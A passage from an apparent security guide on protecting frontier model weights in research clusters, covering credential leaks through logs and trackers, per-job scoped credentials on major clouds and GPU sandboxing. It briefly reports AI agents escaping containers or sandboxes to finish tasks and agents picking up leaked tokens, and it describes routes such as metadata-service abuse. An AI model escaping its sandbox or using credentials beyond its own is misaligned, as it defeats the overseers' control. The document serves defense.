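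With timed elevation, a session normally has little access, and the researcher requests more for a fixed period. When the period ends, the storage service blocks further reads, but any copy she made remains. Elevation also causes delays, especially at night, and people who receive many requests may approve them without much thought.

The following invented figures compare these remedies for the researcher who needs a checkpoint for 4 hours in a 30-day month.

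| Arrangement | Hours of access | Multiple of the 4 hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook left running | 720 | 180 |
| Shutdown one hour after each of 22 eight-hour working days | 198 | about 50 |
| One eight-hour elevation | 8 | 2 |
| Batch job | 4 | 1 |

Session logging helps investigators work out what happened, though it doesn't shorten the time a session has access. What gets logged depends on the tool. In earlier documentation for its hosted workspaces, Anyscale said it kept commands and output from its web terminal, but did not keep output from terminals in JupyterLab (a notebook program) or VS Code (a code editor) after the user closed them. A command log may also show that a researcher started a program but not which files the program opened. Logs need protection because people sometimes type passwords into shells, and saved notebook files can contain secrets too.

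Researchers can do much of their development with sample data and a small model instead of the full dataset and a frontier checkpoint. A mistake or a malicious package then exposes much less. But a sample may omit the rare record that crashes the program, and a small model may not show the behavior the researcher wants to study.

A developer can require researchers to use reviewed batch jobs to run code on frontier checkpoints. A researcher writes and tests the code in a notebook, a colleague reads it, and the platform runs exactly the version the colleague approved. The review may still miss a malicious package, and it slows exploratory work. If each review takes two hours, a researcher who would otherwise try 20 variations in an eight-hour day can try at most four. Approving a program once and letting the researcher change a few numerical settings would avoid most of that delay, provided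 the settings can't point the program to other files or code.

Engineers still need an exception to this rule when a frontier run stalls. The developer could allow shells only for on-call engineers, for a few hours at a time, and record each session. If 40 people can launch jobs under the frontier identity and two of them are on call, only those two could open a shell in the run.

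## How do credentials leak through experiment trackers, notebooks and job logs?

Researchers keep records of their jobs so they can debug and repeat them. A program prints its settings when it starts, and a notebook saves the output it displayed. Many teams also use an experiment tracker, a service that stores each run's settings, results and files for comparison. If a password or access token ends up in one of these records, anyone who can open the record can use that credential until it expires or someone revokes it.

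These readers don't need to launch a job, so the earlier formula for a person's effective access misses them. Let L(p) be the working credentials that person p can find in logs, trackers and saved files, and let A(c) be what credential c opens. The person can then reach

E(p) ∪ A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ … for every credential c in L(p).

In the earlier example, using a separate job identity meant that at most 55 people could read the frontier checkpoints. If a job running under that identity prints its storage token to its log, and all 600 staff can read job logs, then all 600 can read the checkpoints for as long as the token works.

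### How secrets get into the records

Many programs read passwords from environment variables, which are named values that the platform sets before a program starts. Any program the job launches normally inherits them. A researcher investigating why her code behaves differently on the cluster may print all the variables, including the secrets. If she typed a password into the job's settings, the scheduler may also keep those settings where colleagues can view them.

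In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins reports that environment variables on cloud training machines often contain credentials for other systems, such as a tracking server or a company's main data store. He works for IBM X-Force Red, which companies hire to simulate attacks on them.

Command-line arguments, the values typed after a program's name, are even easier to expose. On many Linux machines, any user can list the running programs and their arguments. Some trackers also save the whole command so that a colleague can repeat the run.

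Credentials can also leak through saved settings. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for users of a Harvard research cluster, advises researchers to record every value that changes a result in the run's configuration. This is good scientific practice, and passwords don't belong in that record because they don't change the result. But many scripts keep all their settings in one object, and a script that saves the whole object also saves any password in it.

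Error reports can contain credentials that the researcher doesn't expect. To help with debugging, some tools save the values of a program's variables when it crashes, and these may include a token. Error messages also tend to include the web address that a program failed to open. Some storage links contain an access token, so one failed download can put the token in the log.

A notebook file can keep output after the code that produced it has been deleted. Suppose a researcher prints a token to check it, then deletes the print command without rerunning the cell. The token stays in the saved output. If she shares the notebook through a code repository, the token also stays in the repository's history, even after she removes it from the next version.

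The log service needs credentials of its own, and at SAP, security researchers found its storage keys in its configuration.

### What the trackers record by default

Weights & Biases (W&B) automatically saves everything a program prints, including error messages. According to W&B's *View a specific run in a project*, a run's page also shows the command that started the run, the machine's name and the configuration the script saved. W&B's terminal viewer also lists environment variables, though the documentation doesn't specify which ones.

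W&B's documentation is inconsistent about what code information it collects by default. One page says W&B disables code saving for all teams until an administrator turns it on, but a support article says W&B logs code by default and explains how to stop it. *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* says W&B automatically collects the code repository's address and latest commit, or saved version, while another page treats the commit as part of optional code saving. In the software library that researchers install, the settings that disable code and Git capture are off by default.

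Which credentials end up in the tracker probably depends on the team's settings. A researcher can check by putting made-up passwords in the code, the command and the settings of a short test run, then searching the tracker for them.

The code W&B saves can include changes that the researcher hasn't committed. If she pastes in a key for a quick test and removes it before committing, the copy saved during the test still contains the key, and a scanner that checks only commits will miss it. In notebooks, W&B can save the code from the whole session along with any output the researcher displayed.

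MLflow, an open-source tracker, records less on its own. Its older documentation lists start and end times, the name of the file that launched the run and, for some runs, the Git commit. It does not list console output. The researcher chooses which parameters, measurements and output files to add. But a single command turns on automatic logging, which by default saves trained models and dataset information but not input examples. Databricks, a commercial data platform, starts logging parameters and measurements automatically in many notebooks.

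Other trackers have recorded more. Comet lists command-line arguments, console output, code and uncommitted changes among the things it logs automatically. Neptune's older documentation listed the full text of the script and information from Git.

W&B and Comet can record a secret by accident if a program prints it or a researcher types it in the command. MLflow usually records a secret only if the researcher's own code sends it there.

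### What a tracker or registry credential opens

Experiment trackers often store models as well as measurements. Many include a model registry, which lists the versions a team considers ready to use.

In one of Hawkins's scenarios, an attacker has taken over a data scientist's workstation and found her login for Azure's machine-learning service. One of her notebooks in that service contains the username and password for a separate MLflow server in plain text. With these, the attacker can list and download the models in MLflow's registry.

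Hawkins also describes what an attacker could do with different cloud keys, in scenarios where the attacker finds them in an organization's public code or already has them from another source. The damage depends on each key's permissions.

| Credential | What it allows |
|---|---|
| MLflow username and password | Listing and downloading registered models |
| AWS key with read-only access to SageMaker and storage | Listing and downloading SageMaker's registered models |
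| AWS key that can also write to storage | Replacing a model file with one that runs code when somebody deploys it |
| AWS key with full access to SageMaker | Running code with full privileges on a notebook machine |

Hawkins says he and his colleagues have carried out these attacks in paid exercises for clients, so the attacks work on real systems. He doesn't say how many clients there were or how often the attacks succeeded, and IBM sells security services. His examples involve ordinary company models, and a developer that keeps frontier checkpoints outside its tracker would lose less if a tracker password leaked.

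Storing the weights outside the tracker helps only if the tracker can't fetch them. An MLflow server can be set up to retrieve files from storage with its own permissions, so users don't need storage credentials. According to MLflow, anyone who can log in to such a server can reach every file the server can. If the server can read the bucket that holds the checkpoints, anyone with a password for viewing training curves can read the checkpoints too.

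### Microsoft's 38 TB exposure

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition code on GitHub and gave readers a link for downloading the models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone who has the link use files in Azure storage. The token's creator chooses which files it covers, what people may do with them and when it expires.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that a link the researchers meant for downloading some open-source models gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private data. The files included backups of two employees' workstations, which held passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

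The link also let people change and delete files. The published models were in a format based on pickle, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions that ran malicious code in any job that loaded them. Neither company reports that anyone did so.

The first version of the link expired on 5 October 2021. The next day, somebody updated it to last until 6 October 2051. The expiry presumably broke the public download, and a thirty-year extension was a quick way to repair it. Wiz found the link and reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. By then it had been on GitHub for nearly three years.

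An administrator who inspected the storage account would have seen that it was private. As with the shared job identity, the access list did not show who could read the files. According to Wiz, a user's browser signs this type of token with the account's key, so Azure has no record that the token exists. Revoking a token means replacing the key, which also disables every other link signed with it.

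Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not reconcile this with the passwords Wiz found. The two employees had left by the time Microsoft published its account, so their passwords may no longer have worked.

Microsoft's system for rescanning its public repositories had detected this link earlier, but Microsoft had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. It fixed the cause of that error. It also expanded the detection it supplies to GitHub from links to sensitive content, such as private keys, to any SAS token that has excessive permissions or lasts too long.

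Microsoft now advises customers to limit each link to the fewest files and actions possible, and to have it expire within an hour. This link had to last longer, because people outside Microsoft needed to download the models for years. Wiz's advice to keep files for outsiders in a separate storage account would have suited it better. A read-only link to the models alone could have stayed valid until 2051 without exposing anything Microsoft hadn't meant to publish.

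### How lifetime changes the risk

Most credentials in a job's logs are there by accident, and nobody knows about them. Their lifetime then determines how many are usable at any moment. If r credentials leak per day and each works for T days afterwards, the average number of usable ones is

n = rT.

If a cluster started 90 jobs an hour and one in 10,000 leaked a credential into a log that all staff can read, about 79 credentials would leak in a year.

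| Time each credential works after leaking | Usable leaked credentials at any moment |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.009 |
| 7 days | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 19 |
| No expiry | 79 after the first year, and rising |

Somebody who searched the logs at a random moment would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding a working credential if credentials lasted one hour, but would almost certainly find several if they lasted 90 days. The seven-day row matches the longest life that Azure allows for a SAS token tied to a user's identity instead of the account key.

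An hour is enough for someone already watching the log to copy the 2 TB checkpoint from the earlier example over a fast connection. AI agents make it more likely that a log is read in time, because an agent usually reads the log as soon as its job crashes. If the log contains a token with more access than the agent's own, the agent has that token within seconds.

Credentials that expire quickly protect well against someone who finds an old log, but only narrow permissions limit what someone can do if they read the log before the credential expires. For example, nobody can use the read-only cloud key in Hawkins's scenarios to replace a model file, no matter how long the key lasts.

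### Why public counts say little about a laboratory

Security companies regularly search public code for secrets. Wiz found Microsoft's link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Wiz says its scans show that organizations often use SAS tokens with very long or unlimited lifetimes, but it gives no figures, and it sells the kind of scanning tool it recommends.

Even a careful count of public leaks would be a poor guide to how often credentials leak inside a developer's systems, because it would miss private trackers, job logs and notebooks on shared drives. The internal rate could be higher, since people probably take less care when they expect only colleagues to see a file. It could also be lower if the developer issues short-lived credentials to its jobs and rarely gives researchers a password.

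Scanners also find some secrets more easily than others. Many cloud keys have a recognizable format, but the password for an internal tracking server can be any string of characters. And a count of leaked secrets doesn't measure how much each one exposes. Microsoft's link, which gave access to 38 TB of data, counts as one secret, and so does an expired password for a test database.

A developer can get a more useful figure by searching its own logs and trackers for credentials and checking with the issuing services which ones still work. It should then record what each working credential lets someone read and how many people can see that credential.

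### Which remedies remove the most

Making credentials expire within the hour removes the most risk. It works for every route described here and for ones nobody has thought of, and nobody has to clean last month's logs, because the credentials in them no longer work. But it doesn't cover ordinary passwords, such as the one in Hawkins's notebook, or a permanent key that a job uses to request its temporary ones. The developer has to replace those with credentials that the platform issues to each job.

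The next step is to keep secrets out of job settings. Hawkins recommends that notebooks fetch credentials from encrypted files or from a secrets manager, a service that stores them and checks who is requesting them. The settings, the launch command and the saved configuration then contain only the secret's name. The code can still print the secret after fetching it, but that takes a separate mistake.

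Redaction deals with some of those mistakes. Software can search a job's output for known secrets and replace them before the output leaves the machine. It misses unknown secrets and may miss known ones that a program has split up or encoded. A team can also record less. According to W&B's *Class wandb.Settings*, users can stop W&B from capturing console output, and they can keep uncommitted changes on their own machine instead of uploading them. Losing the console output is the bigger drawback, because researchers need it to find out why a job failed.

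Scanning starts only after the secret is in the record, so someone may use it before the scan finds it. Scanning also depends on people acting on the results, as Microsoft's dismissed finding shows. The team has to revoke the credential as well as delete the line from the log, because someone may already have copied it. Revoking it takes longer if many jobs share it.

Limiting who can read the logs reduces the risk least, because the secret stays in them. Limits are still worth having for jobs that can reach frontier checkpoints. If only the 40 people who can launch those jobs can read their logs, a leaked job token doesn't give any of them access to checkpoints they couldn't already read. For ordinary jobs, strict limits would make it harder for researchers to learn from each other's runs.

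The limits also depend on how an administrator sets up the tracker. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* says visitors don't have to log in unless somebody has enabled authentication. Even then, according to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a user without a matching role gets read access by default. Even with permissions set carefully, a flaw can expose files. OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* describes a missing check in MLflow versions up to 3.10.1 that let users download model files from experiments they had no permission to see.

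## How can each job be given its own identity and only the access it needs?

Per-job credential scoping replaces the shared job identity with a short-lived credential for each job, limited to that job's declared inputs and outputs. Cloud platforms supply most of the parts, but a developer generally has to write the service that connects them.

### From declaration to renewal

Suppose a researcher wants to test a single frontier checkpoint. Her job goes through six steps.

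1. She declares what the job will read and write. Her configuration names one checkpoint folder as input and one results folder as output, and gives the type of job, in this case an evaluation.
2. A submission service checks who she is, whether she belongs to the project, and whether she may use both folders herself. It also records the exact version of the code, usually as a checksum of the container image. For sensitive types of job, it can insist on a version that a colleague has approved.
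3. The scheduler starts the job under an identity that no other job uses.
4. The job proves that identity with a token from the platform. The token names the job and carries a digital signature, so any service that receives it can tell that the platform issued it and that nobody has altered it.
5. A credential service checks the signature, looks up the declaration and returns a storage credential. The credential works for perhaps an hour, and only on the declared folders.
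6. Before the hour ends, the job requests a new credential and the service repeats its checks. If the researcher has lost her access, or the security team has flagged the job, the service refuses.

The credential service uses the stored declaration to decide what access to grant and ignores any list of files that the running code sends. A malicious package in the job can still obtain a credential, but that credential covers only the folders the researcher declared before the package ran.

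The checksum in the second step covers the packages inside the container image, but not code that the job downloads after it starts or loads from a shared folder. The developer should therefore treat shared libraries as declared inputs too, and keep them in folders that few people can change.

Researchers also have to give up permission to create pods directly, because Kubernetes would let them start a pod under the identity of a colleague's job.

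### The intersection rule

As before, let G(p) be the grants that the submitter p holds directly. Let C(t) be the ceiling for job type t, meaning the most that any job of that type may do, and let D(j) be what job j declared. The job's permissions are then

A(j) = G(p) ∩ C(t) ∩ D(j).

In words, the job may do something only if the submitter may do it, the job type allows it and the declaration includes it.

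Everything in A(j) is also in G(p), so launching jobs no longer adds to what a person can reach. The earlier formula for effective access reduces to E(p) = G(p), at least for permissions that come from job identities. An administrator who prints the access list for a checkpoint now sees the people whose jobs can read it.

In the laboratory where 600 people can launch jobs and 15 of them are approved to read frontier checkpoints, the other 585 have no frontier checkpoint in G(p), so their jobs can't read one, whatever those jobs declare. A job launched by one of the 15 can read a frontier checkpoint only if the job is of a suitable type and declares that checkpoint.

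The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much each term contributes. At 90 jobs an hour, the cluster starts 2,160 a day. If the 15 readers submit their proportional share, 54 of those jobs are theirs. Suppose 20 of the 54 are of a type that may load frontier weights, and 9 of those 20 declare a frontier checkpoint.

| Arrangement | People whose jobs could read a frontier checkpoint | Jobs that day that could read one |
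|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | 600 | 2,160 |
| All three terms | 15 | 9 |
| No declared needs | 15 | 20 |
| No ceiling | 15 | Up to 54, depending on what they declare |
| No check of the submitter's rights | 600 | Any job of a suitable type that declares one |

If the credential service doesn't check the submitter's rights, any of the 585 can declare a checkpoint in an evaluation job and receive a credential for that checkpoint. The service would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

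The ceiling matters most when someone has taken over a reader's account. The intruder has that account's grants and can write any declaration, so only the ceiling limits what a job can do. The developer could use it to let only reviewed evaluation code load frontier weights. A ceiling can also restrict combinations of permissions. If jobs that read frontier checkpoints may write only to folders with equally strict access, they can't copy a checkpoint into a folder that the whole company can open.

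Without declarations, each of the other 11 of the 20 jobs could read every frontier checkpoint instead of one, including checkpoints it doesn't need. Any compromised package the job installed could read them too.

In the earlier example, 40 people launched frontier jobs under a separate identity. Under this rule, those who aren't on the access list can no longer run these jobs. The developer has to either add them to the list, which could then grow to as many as 55 names, or give their work to someone already on it. Adding them wouldn't let more people read the checkpoints than before the rule, because they could already read them without being listed.

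When an AI agent submits a job for a researcher, the service can give the job only the access that both the agent's account and the researcher's account allow. The agent can then have less access than the researcher, even when acting for her.

A researcher who is tired of permission errors may declare more access than a job needs, such as a whole bucket instead of a few files. Because each job has its own identity, the storage records show which files it opened, and the platform can compare them with the declaration. If a job declares 30 buckets and reads from only 3, the platform can suggest the shorter list next time.

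A developer doesn't have to give every job its own identity at once. In the example, only 9 of 2,160 daily jobs need a frontier checkpoint. The developer could start with those 9 and leave the rest on a shared identity that no longer has access to the checkpoints.

### How a job proves its identity

Kubernetes already issues suitable tokens. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the software that runs pods on each node requests a signed token for every pod and refreshes it before it expires. Tokens last an hour by default. Each one includes the service account, the pod's name and the pod's unique ID, so a credential service can tell two jobs apart even if they share a service account.

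Kubernetes ties the token to the pod, so the Kubernetes control server stops accepting it once the pod no longer exists. But a service elsewhere that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a token from a finished job until it expires. To prevent this, the credential service has to check each token with the control server.

Kubernetes keeps no central record of these tokens and can't revoke them individually. To cancel a token, an administrator can delete its pod, or delete and recreate the service account, which cancels the tokens of every pod that uses the account. Administrators can still create tokens that never expire, and a developer that relies on short lifetimes should forbid this.

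Each token also has an audience, the service it is meant for. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, the design document for these tokens, makes the recipient responsible for rejecting tokens meant for another service. If the credential service skips that check, an experiment tracker that receives a job's token could use it to request the job's storage credential.

A token's actual lifetime may differ from the requested one. Red Hat's *Chapter 16. Using bound service account tokens* says that OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, changes the lifetime to one year to prevent unexpected failures, and that customers can't change this. This may not apply to every release, so an administrator should check the expiry time in a real token.

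A Kubernetes token proves a job's identity but doesn't by itself give the job access to files in cloud storage. Workload identity federation solves this by letting a cloud provider accept tokens signed by another system. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes how this works in Google's managed Kubernetes service. A program on each node intercepts the job's request for credentials and exchanges the pod's Kubernetes token for a Google Cloud token, which lasts an hour by default, so nobody has to store a permanent key in the job.

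Google Cloud's access rules can name a service account, a namespace or a whole cluster, but not an individual pod, so a developer who wants the rules to distinguish between jobs needs a separate service account for each one. Google Cloud warns that the program on each node may stop working in clusters with more than 3,000 service accounts. At 90 new jobs an hour, a cluster would reach that number if jobs lasted about 33 hours on average, or sooner if nobody deleted the accounts of finished jobs.

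If two clusters in one Google Cloud project contain service accounts with the same name and namespace, Google Cloud treats those accounts as a single identity. A team that controls a test cluster could create an account with the same name and namespace as the frontier training account and receive its access. Google Cloud recommends putting clusters in separate projects or giving their namespaces different names.

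SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, also works outside Kubernetes. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, one implementation, issues an identity in two stages. First, a program on each node proves which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or a key stored in a security chip. Then, when a job requests an identity, this program gets details of the requesting process from the operating system, compares them with a register of known workloads, and returns the matching identity.

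SPIRE can identify a process by its user ID, file path or Kubernetes service account, among other properties. Two jobs with the same registered properties get the same identity, so the scheduler would have to register a unique property for each job. Someone who controls a node's operating system can probably obtain every identity SPIRE has prepared for jobs there, because the SPIRE program on the node stores them in advance. SPIRE limits this exposure by sending each node only the identities registered for it.

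### How the cloud platforms narrow a credential

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all issue a storage credential with fewer permissions than the account behind it. They differ mainly in how much of the intersection rule they apply themselves. Under that rule, a job can do only what both the account's permissions and the credential's own limits allow.

| Platform | Submitter's rights | Job type's ceiling | Declared needs |
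|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The developer's service has to check | The role | The session policy |
| Google Cloud | The developer's service has to check | The service account's permissions | The access boundary |
| Azure | Optional check against a named user's file permissions | The permissions of the account that creates the link | The link's path and permitted actions |

On AWS, a program "assumes" a role, which means that it requests temporary credentials with that role's permissions. It can attach a session policy to the request. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that the credentials then allow only what both the role and the session policy allow. For the researcher who wants to test one checkpoint, the credential service could assume the role for evaluation jobs and attach this policy:

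```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/run-417/step-90000/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::eval-results/job-8812/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the job read the files of one checkpoint, and the second lets it write to one results folder. The job can't delete anything, open another checkpoint or list the contents of either bucket.

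The session policy doesn't name the researcher, and AWS does not consider the caller's permissions when it decides what the new credentials allow. The caller is the credential service in any case, so AWS cannot identify whose job it is. A developer could use session policies for every job and still give all 600 people access to the checkpoints, unless the service checks each researcher's rights before it writes the policy.

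*Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* describes how AWS's managed Kubernetes service can attach session policies to pods automatically. AWS introduced this partly because customers who created a role for every variation in permissions hit the quota of 5,000 roles per account. At 90 jobs an hour, a developer that created a role for each job and never deleted any would reach that quota in less than two and a half days.

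The automatic version attaches the policy to a service account, so all pods under that account share it. A policy can have at most 2,048 characters. Without spaces, the example above takes about 230, which leaves room for roughly 35 more paths of similar length. When an administrator changes a policy, pods may keep receiving credentials with the old permissions for up to 10 seconds.

AWS can also limit access with session tags, which are labels attached to a pod's credentials. The managed service automatically adds tags for details such as the pod's namespace, service account and unique ID, and a storage rule can allow the pod to read only files with a matching tag. If each project has its own namespace, one role can serve all of them without letting one project's jobs read another's data. But customers can't add their own tags to these credentials, so the credentials can't include the submitter's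 name. Customers also can't combine the automatic tags with a session policy.

With either method, the storage bucket's own rules can add a second safeguard. On AWS, an explicit deny always overrides a permission, so a rule that forbids everyone from deleting checkpoints still holds if someone later gives a role too much access.

Google's equivalent is the credential access boundary. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, a program exchanges an ordinary access token for one that works only on listed storage buckets. A condition can further restrict the new token to files whose names start with certain characters. A boundary can have up to ten rules, each for one bucket, and a credential can have only one boundary, so a job that reads from twelve buckets would need two credentials. Boundaries apply only to Cloud Storage. For other services, Google Cloud's *Create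 a downscoped short-lived credential* suggests using several service accounts with different permissions.

The documentation for Google's authentication library describes a token broker much like the credential service in the steps above. Workloads on a private network authenticate to the broker, which returns tokens narrowed to particular buckets. The broker has to do the narrowing because if the job received the broad token and narrowed it itself, malicious code in the job could use the broad one.

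On Azure, a credential service can create a user-delegation link, a signed web address that opens a particular container, directory or file. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the link grants only the access that both its own permissions and those of the account that requested it allow. Microsoft's 38 TB exposure involved a similar link, but that one was signed with the storage account's key.

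The link can also specify a user, and Azure then checks that user's file permissions before allowing the request. Neither session policies nor access boundaries make the storage system check the submitter's own rights. This option requires a storage account with real directories, and the service that creates the links needs a powerful role. The user's ID also appears in Azure's diagnostic logs.

Anyone who obtains a user-delegation link can use it until it expires, which may take up to seven days. Microsoft lets customers limit a link to certain IP addresses, but not when the job runs in the same Azure region as the storage, as most training jobs probably do. Those jobs need network rules instead. Customers can cancel a link early by revoking the key that signed it, but this also cancels every other link signed with that key, and cached permissions can delay the effect.

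### A 21-day run with one-hour tokens

A 21-day training run lasts 504 hours, so it needs 504 one-hour credentials, including the first. The actual number is higher because programs renew early. Google's client libraries request a new token when the old one has less than 3 minutes and 45 seconds left, which means about 538 tokens over the run. Kubernetes' own tokens may change more often. An older Red Hat guide, *Chapter 14. Using bound service account tokens*, says they are replaced after 80 percent of their lifetime, or about 630 times in 21 days.

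The training program has to read the new token each time the token is renewed. A program that reads it only at the start will pass a 20-minute test and then fail after an hour, so developers should test with tokens that last only a few minutes.

If one in 10,000 renewals fails and the program doesn't retry, the run has about a 5 percent chance of losing access at some point. If each of 500 nodes renews separately, the run makes 252,000 requests, and about 25 will fail. Renewing at 80 percent of the credential's lifetime leaves 12 minutes for retries, which should be enough to recover from isolated failures.

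Retries don't help if the credential service is down for several hours. The run can continue with data it has already loaded, but it will stall when it needs to load more or save a checkpoint. So the developer will want at least two copies of the service, in places that don't fail together.

Credentials that last longer need fewer renewals. AWS's *API AssumeRole* gives a range from 15 minutes to 12 hours, which would mean 2,016 renewals in 21 days at the shortest duration and 42 at the longest. With 12-hour credentials, however, a job may keep its access for up to 12 hours after its submitter has lost hers. A credential service on AWS may not be able to issue credentials that last this long, because it would normally run under one role and assume another, and AWS limits such sessions to an hour.

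The check at each renewal can also stop a run that has nothing wrong with it. If the submitter leaves the company on day 10, her grants disappear and the next renewal fails. The project needs a way to transfer the run to another approved person before her account closes.

Refusing to renew a job's credentials doesn't remove what the job has already read, so a security team that wants to cut off a run also has to stop the job.

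### Thousands of workers at once

A large run may start 10,000 worker processes in the same minute. Google Cloud's standard quota is 6,000 token exchanges a minute, although customers can request more. If every worker requests its own token, the last ones must wait at least 100 seconds, and those that don't wait get errors. The program that supplies tokens on each Google node also needs a few seconds before it will answer a new pod, so a worker that tries only once may fail even if the quota isn't exceeded.

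The simplest solution is for the workers on each node to share a credential. With eight workers per node, the run needs 1,250 exchanges instead of 10,000, which uses about 13 seconds' worth of the quota. Sharing barely weakens security, because the workers belong to the same job and run the same code with the same permissions. The storage records will identify the job and perhaps the node, but not the worker.

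Credentials issued together expire together, so the same rush would recur every hour. A random delay before each renewal spreads out the requests. For Google Cloud, the credential service can also create tokens with narrower access itself. Google Cloud's *Package com.google.auth.credentialaccessboundary (1.32.1)* describes a library that does this with fewer calls to Google's token service, and recommends it when a program needs many different tokens.

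### Resuming a run from its own checkpoints

An interrupted run has to load its last checkpoint to resume. Per-job identities make this harder because the restarted job gets a new identity, which doesn't automatically have access to the files the old job wrote.

The service can solve this by recording which run each job belongs to. A job that continues run 417 may then read and write run 417's folder if its submitter has access and the code version is acceptable. It gets no access to any other run's checkpoints. If the scheduler restarts the job automatically, the service should use the original submitter and declaration, because the scheduler's account would probably have far more access.

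Under Google's boundaries, a condition on file names can make a restarted run fail even though it has permission to open the checkpoint it needs. A restarted program often lists the files in a folder to find the newest checkpoint. Google Cloud explains that such a condition lets the program read the files but not list them, because a list request applies to the whole bucket. An engineer in a hurry might fix this by allowing access to the entire bucket, which would expose every other run's checkpoints.

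The proper fix is to add a second condition that lets the program list only names that begin with the run's folder. The program could also save the newest checkpoint's location in a file with a fixed name, so it wouldn't need to list anything.

A run that can write to its folder may also be able to damage its earlier checkpoints. Letting the run add files but not delete them helps, though on many storage systems it can still overwrite a file by writing another with the same name. Keeping old versions of each file protects against that.

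### Slurm and shared file systems

Tokens don't help much when a job opens files through a mounted folder, because access then depends on the job's user ID. On a Slurm cluster this is normally the submitter's own ID, so the rule's submitter term is already in place but the other two terms are missing. Any job started by one of the 15 readers, even one that only draws graphs, can therefore open every checkpoint that reader can.

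SPIRE can give identities to programs on such a cluster because it can recognize a process by its user ID. SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs* describes a program receiving the identities registered for the user it runs as. All of one person's jobs would then have the same identity, unless the scheduler supplied something more specific.

The platform can assign each job a temporary user number and give that number access to the declared folders. The file server then enforces the whole rule without any change to the researcher's code. But when the job ends, its output belongs to a user who no longer exists, so the platform has to transfer ownership of the files to the researcher. It also has to avoid reusing a number while any file or permission still refers to it.

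The platform can also mount only the declared folders into the job's container. This is easier to set up, but it works only if the code can't mount other folders or become root on the node, since root access would let it use another user's ID.

It may be simpler to take frontier checkpoints off the shared file system. The developer can keep them in storage that requires a token and have the job copy the files it needs to the node's own disk. Copying a large checkpoint delays the job's start, though a training cluster's internal network is usually fast. The platform also has to erase the disk before the next job starts on that node.

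### Ways around the scheme

The intersection rule limits only the job's own credentials. If the code can also obtain the node's credentials from the metadata service, its access becomes

(G(p) ∩ C(t) ∩ D(j)) ∪ N(n).

SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that pods can reach the cloud's metadata service by default, including on the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Any job on a node can then get the node account's credentials, so if that account can read the checkpoints, restricting each job's own identity doesn't protect them.

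AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* describes two ways to close this route. An administrator can add a network rule that blocks pods from the metadata service's address, or require the newer version of the service and limit its replies to one network hop, which normally keeps them from reaching a container. Google's identity federation replaces the metadata service available to each pod with one that supplies only that pod's own identity.

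Both providers' methods need extra care with pods that use the node's network connection instead of their own. Google Cloud says its replacement service does not intercept requests from such pods. Ordinary research jobs seldom need this setting, so the submission service can reject jobs that use it.

The node still needs its own account, so the developer should block the job from reaching that account and also remove the account's access to checkpoints. If the block fails, the job gains permission to write logs but not to read frontier weights.

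A job may also get around the rule by using shared network services or another job's credential. Developers can make credentials harder to pass on by keeping them outside the sandbox where the code runs, so the code can use them but can't copy them.

The credential service is the most attractive target because it needs access to every declared folder to issue credentials for them. An intruder who controls it can reach whatever any job could. Its signing key, if stolen, would be at least as useful to an intruder as the package service's key was to OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

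The service should therefore run outside the research cluster, accept only a few kinds of request and keep its signing key in hardware that doesn't release it. A developer can also run two credential services, one for ordinary data and one for frontier checkpoints. The ordinary-data service would have no permission to read the checkpoints. In the earlier example, the checkpoint service would handle nine jobs a day, few enough for a security team to look at each one.

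## How is untrusted experiment code isolated on GPU machines?

Per-job credentials limit what a job can request from storage. They don't stop code that takes over the node itself, where other jobs keep their own credentials and open files. If an intruder controls node n while jobs j₁ to jₘ are running on it, the intruder can reach

N(n) ∪ A(j₁) ∪ A(j₂) ∪ … ∪ A(jₘ).

A sandbox should keep code from getting that far. Sandboxing matters most for untrusted code, which nobody responsible for the system has reviewed. OpenAI moved its research workloads into virtual-machine sandboxes in July 2026, after its agents escaped from a container. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

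### What a container shares with its host

A container gives a program its own folders, list of running programs and network address. But all the containers on a node share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, such as a call to open a file. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls can let a program in one container take over the node.

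Code that can use a GPU has more software to attack. To use an NVIDIA GPU, a program needs NVIDIA's driver, which is large and normally runs inside the host's kernel with full privileges. Many of the program's requests reach the driver through ioctl, a general-purpose system call whose effect depends on the device. *GPU Support*, part of the documentation for Google's gVisor sandbox, describes ioctl as a source of many bugs in any kernel because of its complexity.

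A GPU can also read and write the machine's main memory without involving the CPU, and the kernel doesn't check each transfer. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can restrict which memory a device may reach, but only if the operator has turned it on and configured it properly.

Large training runs use a similar shortcut between nodes called remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data straight from one machine's memory to another's. These transfers bypass the kernel's normal network software, so firewalls and Kubernetes network rules enforced there don't apply to them. Operators have to separate this traffic in the network cards and switches instead.

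### Flaws in NVIDIA's container software

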